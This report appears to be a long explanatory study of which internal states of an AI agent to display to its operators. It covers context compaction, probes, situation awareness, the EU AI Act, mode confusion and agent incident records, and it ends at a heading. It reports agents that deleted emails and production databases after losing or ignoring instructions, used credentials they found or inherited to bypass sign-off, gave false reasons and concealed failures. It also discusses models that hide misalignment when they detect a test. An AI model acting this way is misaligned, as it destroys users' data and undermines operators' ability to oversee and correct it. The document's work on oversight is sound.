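# Choosing which internal states of an AI agent to show its human operators

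## What it means to show an operator an AI agent's internal state

An AI agent is a system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. Its operator is the person who supervises it and can pause, redirect or stop it. The operator usually sees a transcript of the agent's messages, its commands and their results, which leaves out much of what determines the agent's next step.

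Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a large repository without touching the billing folder. Three hours later, the transcript shows the agent renaming files, running tests and removing an unused module. These actions look fine, but the developer cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent is allowed to delete files without asking, which depends on a permission setting, or whether it still has the instruction about the billing folder.

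An agent can lose instructions during a long session because its language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context. When the context is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95% of its limit, the software around the model requests a summary of the work so far, discards the full history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions that had undergone compaction and extracted 269 constraints that users had given beforehand. The next summary had dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. These figures come from a language model's judgments, and a second model counted somewhat more losses overall. Their explanation is that an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its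 own files, while an instruction to stay out of a folder exists only in the conversation. An agent that has lost such an instruction therefore keeps working competently, which gives the operator little reason to suspect a problem.

This happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, with her email in February 2026. She had told her agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger and triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. In the exchange that Willison (2026) reproduced, she asks the agent at 6:00 what it is doing, then orders it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it keeps deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

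Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment with 100 sessions. No agent deleted email before compaction, but 30 did afterwards, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the instruction. Across all 100 sessions, the summary lost the instruction in 75, and in 47 of those the agent deleted nothing. Those 47 sessions matter more to an operator than the deletions, because the operator could not have told from the agents' behaviour that the instruction was gone.

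### States in the software and states in the network

A hidden state is a fact about the agent or its situation that its ordinary output does not reveal. Some hidden states are in the software around the model, and others are in the model itself. An operator can trust reports of states in the software much more than reports of states in the model.

The software has ordinary variables for the agent's permissions, the queue of actions waiting to run, the amount of context remaining, and whether the safety monitor started. A line of code can read a permission setting such as "delete without asking", and the result is right unless the code has a bug.

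The model is a neural network, which processes text by computing successive layers of numbers called activations. Whatever the network represents about the task, the user or itself, it represents in those numbers. There is no variable named "user has approved deletion" for a programmer to look up, so the state has to be estimated. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or direction that they apply to the activations to estimate whether a given state is present. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used the word for simple classifiers trained separately from the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points, which take measurements without influencing what they measure. A probe is less specific than a thermometer, though, because it responds to whatever happened to distinguish its training examples.

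The lost instruction belongs partly to each kind. Software can check whether the sentence about the billing folder is still in the context, but its presence doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it. In another condition of the email experiment, Wang and colleagues restated the instruction immediately after compaction, so it was certainly in the context, and agents still deleted email without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. A display showing "instruction present" would have been accurate in every session but wouldn't have helped in those 13.

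A reading is the value that a probe or a software sensor gives for one state at one moment, such as "the current summary no longer contains the billing instruction". A designer could use this reading in an indicator, an alarm or an interlock. An indicator, such as a grey label beside the agent's name, displays the reading without interrupting the operator. An alarm interrupts the operator and calls for a response. An interlock automatically blocks the next delete command. However, a busy operator may overlook the label, needless alarms make people less responsive to all alarms (alert fatigue), and an interlock that acts on a wrong reading halts good work.

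### The 2023 proposal for AI dashboards

The case for giving AI systems such instruments owes much to a short speculative essay, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that cars have gas gauges, ovens have thermometers and coffeemakers have blinking lights, because people use machines more safely when they know what is going on inside. Chatbots had only text. Although text can express nearly anything, a chatbot may have internal states that it cannot or will not put into words. So they proposed a second display beside the conversation that would report the system's internal state in real time.

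Viégas and Wattenberg's argument depends on the conjectures that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with, and that these models are a natural thing for a display to show. Their working example was the touchscreen in a Tesla, which draws the surrounding cars and lanes as the vehicle has detected them. This helps the driver judge how far to trust the vehicle. Tesla's engineers designed that model of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that training produces comparable models inside a network without anybody designing them. They had some evidence. Researchers had found single neurons that respond to recognisable concepts, and a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello turned out to contain a representation of the board. Viégas and Wattenberg also granted that the opposite view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of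 statistics, was plausible. A dashboard could still work if their conjecture is only partly true, because it can show the few interpretable models in a network even if the rest is inscrutable statistics.

Viégas and Wattenberg thought two of these models would matter in almost any application. One is the "User Model", the network's model of the person using it. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. When ChatGPT advised one user in Portuguese on clothes for a formal event, it used masculine forms until she mentioned a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network holds a value for the user's gender in every language, and that Portuguese just makes it visible. They added that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. An agent's model of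 the user might include whether that user has approved a deletion, which can matter more than advice about clothes.

"The System Model and the User Model" uses the term "System Model" for a network's model of itself. The definition is deliberately loose and includes any internal feature that bears on the system's overall behaviour. The paper avoids the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. Its simplest example of such a feature is whether the system is currently producing fiction or fact. Features related to deception would have the clearest value for safety.

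For the display, they favoured old-fashioned gauges and lights, which already suit key facts that are yes-or-no values or single quantities. A dial can also show an abstract quantity that has no counterpart in human feeling or facial expression. A cartoon face would imply far more about the system than the data justify, while something that looks like a machine part reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. They also wanted designers to leave instability visible. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, and a driver who sees this learns something true about the sensors. Similarly, a user who sees a display flicker between "adult" and "child" learns that the system needs to be told which is correct.

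They called all this "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a System Model or a User Model in any large system. They also raised the possibility that a system might learn to fool the instrument, without resolving it. Researchers have since built such displays and tested them with users, as in the controlled study in *Neural Transparency* (2025).

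Viégas and Wattenberg had chatbots in mind, where a person reads each reply as it arrives, and everything on their imagined dashboard comes from the neural network. Their proposal needs to be extended for agents, which can run for hours with nobody reading and can delete things. An agent's operator needs to see the permission setting and the state of the context at least as much as any reading from the activations, and those software values are easier to get and to trust.

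### Why choosing is the hard part

In their follow-up, *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) were more confident that researchers could extract useful readings, and suggested that a few important dimensions might give users enough transparency. Those few would have to be chosen from an enormous number of candidates.

Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, has 64 layers. Its main stream of activations carries 5,120 numbers at each layer, or 327,680 for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers mean little individually, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a combination of learned "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and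 each ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The model's developers, the Qwen Team, released dictionaries of about 80,000 features per layer in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), or roughly five million features in total. Depending on the version, 3,200 or 6,400 of these are active at any one token. If a single agent runs at 50 tokens a second, the smaller figure comes to 160,000 active values every second.

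These totals are not a census of the network's states, because they depend on how finely the researcher chooses to divide them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, trained at three sites in every layer. For the same layer of the same model, it offers versions with 16,000 features, 256,000 and, at some layers, a million. It also reports features in different layers that stand for roughly the same concept. Most features are of no interest to an operator. For example, one that Google DeepMind (2024) described from an earlier release of more than 30 million features seems to respond to idioms. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept can also try to train a probe for it, so a designer has no complete list of states to choose from.

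Viégas and Wattenberg expected an "embarrassment of riches" in the features that could be shown, and thought the choice among them would probably be the most important decision in the interface. They advised experimenting extensively, giving safety-related features special prominence, and having the display highlight whatever changes suddenly. The last criterion is not enough on its own, because a sudden change may be unimportant. A jump from fact to fiction is alarming in a legal memo but appropriate when the user has just asked for a story. They also noted that some useful information is better left off the screen. For example, a coding assistant may have an accurate estimate of the developer's skill, which some developers would not like to see.

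The operator's attention is already stretched. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervision as a problem of allocating limited attention across many agents, where the operator first has to work out which agents deserve scrutiny. An operator with 20 agents and five dials for each has 100 dials to watch.

### Situation awareness as the standard

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses situation awareness as a well-tried standard for judging whether a display does its job. Mica Endsley defined the concept in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies it to AI. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. The National Academies report cites a meta-analysis in which 47 studies, across a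 range of fields, found that situation awareness predicted performance.

In the case of the billing folder, the developer reaches the first level by seeing that the agent is allowed to delete without asking and that its latest summary lacks the instruction. The second level is realising that, together, these facts mean nothing now prevents the agent from deleting the folder. The third is seeing that the queued clean-up job will reach the folder in about two minutes. A display can fail to support any of these levels. It might show the name of a mode to an operator who doesn't know what the agent will do in it, which is one form of mode confusion.

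Readings from the network need the same treatment. The Qwen Team describe a model that began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and they traced the fault to a strongly active feature, number 6159. An operator who sees only "Feature 6159 is high" can perceive the reading but not understand it. The label "Chinese-language text" supplies the meaning. Projection also requires knowing how often an answer drifts into Chinese once the feature is high, which a label doesn't include.

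Operators also need to become aware of a problem while they can still act on it. Yue could see the deletion commands scrolling past, but her first message asked what was going on, so she had the first level of awareness without the second. By the time she understood, she had no working control within reach. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists situation awareness, the authority to intervene and the time to act among the conditions of effective supervision. It also draws on older research which found that more automation improves routine performance and often lightens the workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar effect on developers who supervise coding agents. They lose touch with the code they are supposed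 to review and then struggle to fix even simple faults. A display therefore has to make up for the awareness that operators lose because the agent is competent.

The National Academies list what a person may need to know about an AI system, including its status, goals, confidence and projected actions. They add that displays should match each role, because people with different responsibilities need different information. The developer in the example needs to know about deletion rights and the billing folder. A security officer watching the same agent may care little about either and instead want to know which passwords it can read.

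## Starting from the operator's decisions and the record of failures

The developer and the security officer need different displays because they make different decisions. A designer can therefore start from those decisions, which are far fewer than the features in a network. A developer supervising a coding agent can usually approve or refuse a command, pause the agent, narrow its permissions, ask it a question, take over the work, stop it, or undo what it did. For each of these actions, the designer asks which unseen fact would make the developer choose differently.

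An operator deciding whether to approve a deletion needs to know what the command will destroy and whether it can be recovered. Narrowing permissions requires knowing what the agent's passwords and access keys can reach, which may be far more than the task needs. A developer who takes over from the agent needs to know which changes are half finished. So does an operator deciding whether to stop it, because an agent that halts while moving a database may leave it in a worse state than one that finishes. Undoing an action depends on whether a backup exists and how long it will last.

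Asking the agent differs from the other options because the answer is just more text from the same model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that agents give reasons that did not drive their actions and file reports that conceal failures. Some sign of when an answer needs checking would help here.

A state that changes none of these choices does not belong on the display. Suppose a probe could detect that the agent believes a small company owns the repository. The developer would approve and refuse the same commands with or without this information, so the display should omit it. Which states are worth showing depends on the operator's role and the available controls. A fact that is useless to the developer may matter to the security officer, and a new control, such as an undo button, can make a previously useless fact worth showing.

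### Tracing one decision down to its facts

Human factors researchers have a method for this, called goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed along with her work on situation awareness. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal into subgoals, and writes down the decisions each subgoal involves. Under each decision, the analyst lists what the operator must perceive, understand and anticipate. The list includes what operators would ideally like to know, whether or not their present equipment can supply it, because an analysis limited to available information would tend to reproduce the existing screen.

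For example, a pilot deciding whether to continue to the planned airport or divert to another has to perceive the fuel remaining, the rate of use and the weather at both airports. The pilot then has to use these facts to understand whether the fuel covers the route plus a reserve, and to anticipate how much would be left after circling for 20 minutes. A fuel gauge shows only the fuel remaining, so the pilot has to work out the rest.

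Suppose the developer from the earlier example has an hour-long meeting and must decide whether to leave the agent running. The goal is a tidy repository with nothing damaged outside the task. The developer needs to see the permission setting, the commands waiting to run, how full the context is, whether the billing instruction is still in it, and whether the safety monitor is on. They also need to understand whether anything besides the agent's own compliance protects the billing folder, and whether deleted files could be restored. Finally, they need to predict what will happen during the hour. If the context is 70% full and fills by one percentage point every two minutes, it will reach 90% in 40 minutes, so the agent may summarise its history during the meeting and perhaps lose the instruction.

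This trace already improves on the obvious display. "Context 70% full" is accurate, but the developer needs "summary due in about 40 minutes." Software readings can supply every relevant fact here except whether the network will act on the billing instruction while it is still in context, which would require looking at the activations.

### What EU law will require

European legislators have drawn up their own list of what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

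- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The last two are actions, and they correspond roughly to refusing, undoing, pausing and stopping. The others concern what the overseer knows. Article 14 calls for suitable interface tools but does not name any state they should show. The actions do imply some states, because overseers cannot sensibly reverse an output without knowing what is reversible, or expect a safe halt without knowing what is half finished. Deciding when a provider has done enough is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight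 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

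The transparency duties in Article 50 did start on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't help an operator who already knows. A coding agent that tidies repositories would probably not count as high-risk, so for its designer Article 14 is little more than a useful checklist.

### What 695 incidents add

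Task analysis depends on experienced operators, and few people have supervised AI agents for long. Experienced operators' habits can also mislead them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. If asked what they need on a screen, they might well request the plan and the test results. A record of past failures helps correct for these habits.

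The most relevant record is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, in which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents by what broke down between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against its news sources and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent by their definition.

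Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of the breakdown in 200 incidents and grouped these into failure modes, which the team revised over more than 16 rounds. The two then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement on each mode ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also recorded the agent's autonomy as "low" if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and "high" if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high. One incident can belong to several modes, so the counts below add up to more than the total of 695 incidents.

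| Failure mode | What goes wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
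| Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the intended role over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
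| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or tasks | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
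| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |

Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots, and unclear provenance ranks second overall largely because of cases such as ChatGPT attributing invented articles to real Guardian reporters. The right-hand column is the most relevant to an operator of agents. Boundary violation still comes first there, but "no timely intervention" rises from sixth place to second.

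Even that column does not give rates, because nobody knows how many sessions agents ran without trouble. The collections depend on what becomes public, so they probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. They also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so comparing the columns partly means comparing older systems with newer ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not picked up and found 23 that qualified. Extrapolating to all 2,775 such records gives about 228 missed incidents, although all 23 fitted the existing modes.

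The low count for limited visibility is especially hard to interpret, because people rarely report what they never saw. For example, some sessions in the email experiment lost the instruction but deleted nothing, and in real use nobody would have reported them. The counts, 261 for boundary violations and 38 for limited visibility, are therefore a poor basis for dividing screen space between the two. The record is better used as a set of cases for checking whether a proposed indicator would have helped anyone.

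In some cases, operators don't need an indicator. The app-building tool Lovable generated a login check with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked, and the flaw appeared in more than 170 applications. Trying to log in without an account would have exposed it more directly than any reading of the agent's state.

### Four incidents and the time available

For each recorded failure, the designer has to ask which fact would have helped, and whether an operator who saw it could have acted in time.

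Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. It would have helped the operators to know that the agent had the engineer's access and needed nobody else's approval. This was true before the agent changed anything, so there was time to narrow its permissions.

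A founder lacked a similar fact in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted their production database during a freeze on all changes. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and nothing enforced it. A status of "freeze requested, delete rights still active" would have been more accurate than "freeze on".

In the second of the four cases, the harmful action was queued before it ran. In 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, nobody noticed the queued instructions until the wallet had lost 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. The right indicator would have been "Large transfer pending", but it is unclear whether anyone had time to read it, because neither incident collection records how many actions separate the last human input from the harm. An indicator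 also works only if somebody is looking at it, and this one would have been on a dashboard that the attacker had already reached. A compulsory delay on large transfers, with an alert sent through another channel, looks like a better answer.

Summer Yue had time to act when an agent was deleting her inbox, but no working control. A notice that the summary had dropped her instruction could have reached her before the first deletion, while she could still pause the agent or restrict its access to the mailbox. Restating the instruction would have been less reliable than either, since it did not stop every agent in the experiment. Once the deletions began, she did not know that messages from her phone would not stop the agent, and it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended the process at her computer. Before starting an agent, an operator should know which stop controls work.

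On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. No display would have helped in that time. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live customer data, and Railway, the cloud provider, deleted it without asking for confirmation.

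ICAEW, an accountancy body, reports that the founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. If so, he had as good a view as any dashboard could have given him. Even reading the command might not have been enough, because it identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Abdelwahab's Railway article, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command. To prevent the deletion, a person would have had to know that this string meant the live database, decide that deleting it was wrong, and stop a single request already on its way.

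There were earlier opportunities to prevent this. The token gave access to everything in the account, and a scan of the files within the agent's reach could have revealed that before the work began. An approval step could also have blocked the call, provided it showed the operator "live customer database" instead of the identifier. Railway recovered the data. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), by 1 May it had made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were. An operator who sees "live database due for deletion in 47 hours" now has time to cancel, whereas news of an immediate, final deletion came too late to act on.

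Operators may fail to respond even when they have time and a warning. The taxonomy includes a Tesla driver who died in 2016 after months of routine Autopilot use. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his final trip, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

### Ten candidate states

The incident records contain little evidence of what was happening inside the networks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues based each failure mode on observable evidence in the source reports and chose not to infer intentions or mental states, so a category such as "deceptive intent" could not have emerged. The agents' own explanations are weak evidence too, because a model can produce a plausible confession whether or not its activations represented any doubt at the time. After deleting the PocketOS database, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead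 of verifying. An operator could have checked a guess, which makes uncertainty an attractive state to show, but the confession does not establish that the agent was uncertain when it acted.

The case for showing some internal states comes from safety research instead. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warn that a model that can tell it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with those of its developers. A sign that the agent has recognized a test could help whoever approves the deployment decide whether to rely on the test and give the agent more access, but a developer in the middle of a session could do little with it.

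Drift in character has at least one clear example. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to cut prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. The problem was clearer in the accumulated results than in any single exchange, so a record of behaviour over time may reveal it without a probe.

The ten candidates in the table are not ranked. "Mode" means a setting that changes how the agent responds to the same instruction, such as planning only or acting without approval. "Written reasoning" is the text a model produces while working out what to do. Where the last column mentions activations, they are a place to look for the state, but a reliable way to read it may not exist.

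| Candidate state | Decision it informs | Where it could be read |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Whether to leave the agent unattended or make it ask first | Software: the current setting |
| Scope of authority | Whether to narrow permissions or replace an access token before work starts | Software: permissions, and any credentials in files the agent can open |
| Pending irreversible actions | Whether to approve, refuse or pause | Software: the action queue, with a check on whether each target is recoverable |
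| Lost instructions | Whether to pause, restate the instruction or enforce it as a permission | Software: a comparison of the summary with the user's original words; activations for whether the network is acting on them |
| Monitoring status | Whether to let the agent start or continue | Software: a regular signal from the safety monitor |
| Uncertainty | Whether to ask, verify a claim or take over | Activations; written reasoning |
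| Belief that it is being tested | Whether to rely on a test result when granting more access | Activations; written reasoning |
| Deceptive intent | Whether to stop the agent and check its reports independently | Activations; a comparison of its reports with the action log |
| Shortcut-taking | Whether to reject the work or inspect how it passed its tests | Software: changes to test files; activations; written reasoning |
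| Drift in character | Whether to restart from a clean context or withdraw the agent | Software: behaviour over days or weeks; activations |

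## Showing the agent's mode, permissions and monitoring status

An operator can read a mode label correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do next. Airline pilots have the same problem with autopilots, and researchers have studied it for decades.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. Psychologists first described such errors in people using simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this idea was too narrow for modern airliners. A flight management system, the computer that can fly an aircraft from takeoff to landing, carries out long sequences by itself and changes modes along the way, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods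 call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

Mode confusion is a failure of mode awareness. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) defines it to include both crews who believe they are in a different mode from the real one and crews who don't fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes. A clearer mode label helps only the first group.

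### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for it. Each flew with an instructor who acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. The researchers planned events to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding and asked questions during quiet stretches.

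Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle sets takeoff power, and below 64 knots it pushes the throttle levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Thirteen of the 20 (65%) did not understand how the autothrottle controls the aircraft during takeoff, and another three knew how it worked but had not applied that knowledge to the abort. Of the four who included the step, one was only following what seemed to be standard procedure.

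The researchers also asked the pilots which mode indications would appear during the takeoff roll. The two most important are "N1", which means the autothrottle is controlling thrust, and "THR HOLD", which means the pilot can now move the levers. Five pilots named both, and only one predicted the full sequence.

The researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely. Sarter and Woods concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to signal a fault.

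This was a small study of one type of aircraft, but later work is consistent with its findings. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. Although the display showed every change normally, 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode.

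Pilots also misjudged their own understanding. "I never knew that I did not know this," one told Sarter and Woods afterwards. If a designer asks operators whether they understand an agent's modes, they may confidently say yes even though they would fail a test like this one.

### Three ways to misjudge a mode

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces mode problems to three sources: people misidentify the current mode, don't understand how the system behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next change will do. Most of the pilots in the takeoff exercise had the second problem, so a bigger "N1" would not have helped them.

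An unintended mode change contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods discuss. One of the aircraft's modes, OPEN DESCENT, let the engines go to idle and ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. There were at least three ways to enter it, including selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was close to its previous target altitude. The pilot apparently did this without realising that it would change the mode as well as the target altitude. The crew discovered this only 10 seconds before impact, which was too late for the idling engines to recover.

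Degani and colleagues also point out that a complex system has several components, each with its own modes. The system's status at any moment is a list of all the active modes, so a label that names only one can be accurate and still leave out the setting that matters.

### The modes of coding agents in 2026

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can do, ranging from only reading files, to writing in the project folder, to full access. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. When the policy is "never", a read-only sandbox still limits Codex to reading files, but with full access it can change files anywhere and use the network without asking. An indicator that showed only "approval: never" would look the same in both cases.

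Anthropic's Claude Code combines most of this into six named modes. The table follows Anthropic's *Permission modes* as it stood in November 2026.

| Mode | What the agent does | What the label can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access | Settings files call it "default", although most interactive sessions now start in auto mode |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking | It can also move and delete files there |
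| Plan | Investigates and proposes changes without making them | In some sessions the software does not block edits |
| Auto | Acts while a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the operator | Most reads and edits in the project folder skip the review |
| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need approval | The name could suggest that the agent acts freely |
| Bypass permissions | Acts immediately, with almost no prompts or safety checks | Rules that forbid particular actions still apply |

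A developer who wants the billing folder left alone could easily misread "accept edits on", because that mode also lets the agent run deletion commands inside the project folder without approval. The status bar shows "plan mode on" whether or not the software is blocking edits. Normally it blocks them until the operator approves the plan, but in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, only the model's instructions keep it from editing.

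An operator's choice about a single item can also change the mode, and so how the system treats everything after it, as the pilot's choice did at Bangalore. Approving a plan switches the session to the mode named in the chosen option. Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan, so a developer who presses it to leave plan mode could instead set the agent to work. Auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the operator for approval. Approving the next action resumes auto mode.

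The starting mode can also change between sessions. A recent version of Claude Code made Auto the built-in starting mode for all interactive sessions, and a notice appears the first time a session starts this way. If Auto is unavailable, the session starts in Manual, so a developer who leaves for a meeting expecting an hour's work may return to find that the agent stopped in the first minute to ask a question.

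Better labels can only partly make up for a complicated set of modes. Sarter and Woods put reducing the number and complexity of modes first among their remedies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out design options for the software around a model, presents a choice between many precise modes and five or six that each have "one name and one plain promise". Rosenkrans describes a proposed Boeing autopilot with seven modes instead of the usual 25 or so, and labels such as CLIMB that state what the aircraft will do. For an agent, the label "Can delete files in this project without asking" would be a similar improvement on "accept edits on".

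### Subagents and background runs

An agent may have more authority than its operator intended because it inherited somebody's credentials, as Amazon's Kiro did. It can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task, and their permissions depend on the product. In Claude Code's auto mode, each subagent's actions go through the same checks as its parent's, and the software ignores any mode set in the subagent's own configuration. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, subagents inherit only the rules that forbid actions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents. A rule that makes the parent ask before acting would therefore not carry over.

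The parent's label is therefore not a safe summary of the whole group. Suppose an agent that asks before every edit has started four subagents, one of which can edit without asking. The message "1 of 5 agents can edit without asking" would be easier to read than five separate labels and would draw attention to the exception.

Sometimes the subordinate is a separate agent program that holds its own mode setting. If an attacker manipulates that agent, it may be able to raise its own mode. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes keeping the mode in the controlling software as stronger, but marks this judgment only as "believed". The indicator should take its value from the component that actually blocks actions, not from a settings file that the agent can edit.

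Agents that run in the background may behave differently from interactive ones in the same mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval when it runs in a terminal. In an automated run with nobody to ask, it refuses anything that would need approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it. In Auto mode, an interactive session asks the operator the first time the agent reads a file outside the project folder, while a background session reads the file without asking. After repeated blocks, an automated run without an approval tool can't fall back on prompting the operator, so the agent carries on with other work. A display for background agents should show the actual behaviour, such as "refusing: nobody available to approve".

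### Rules that software enforces and rules that the agent remembers

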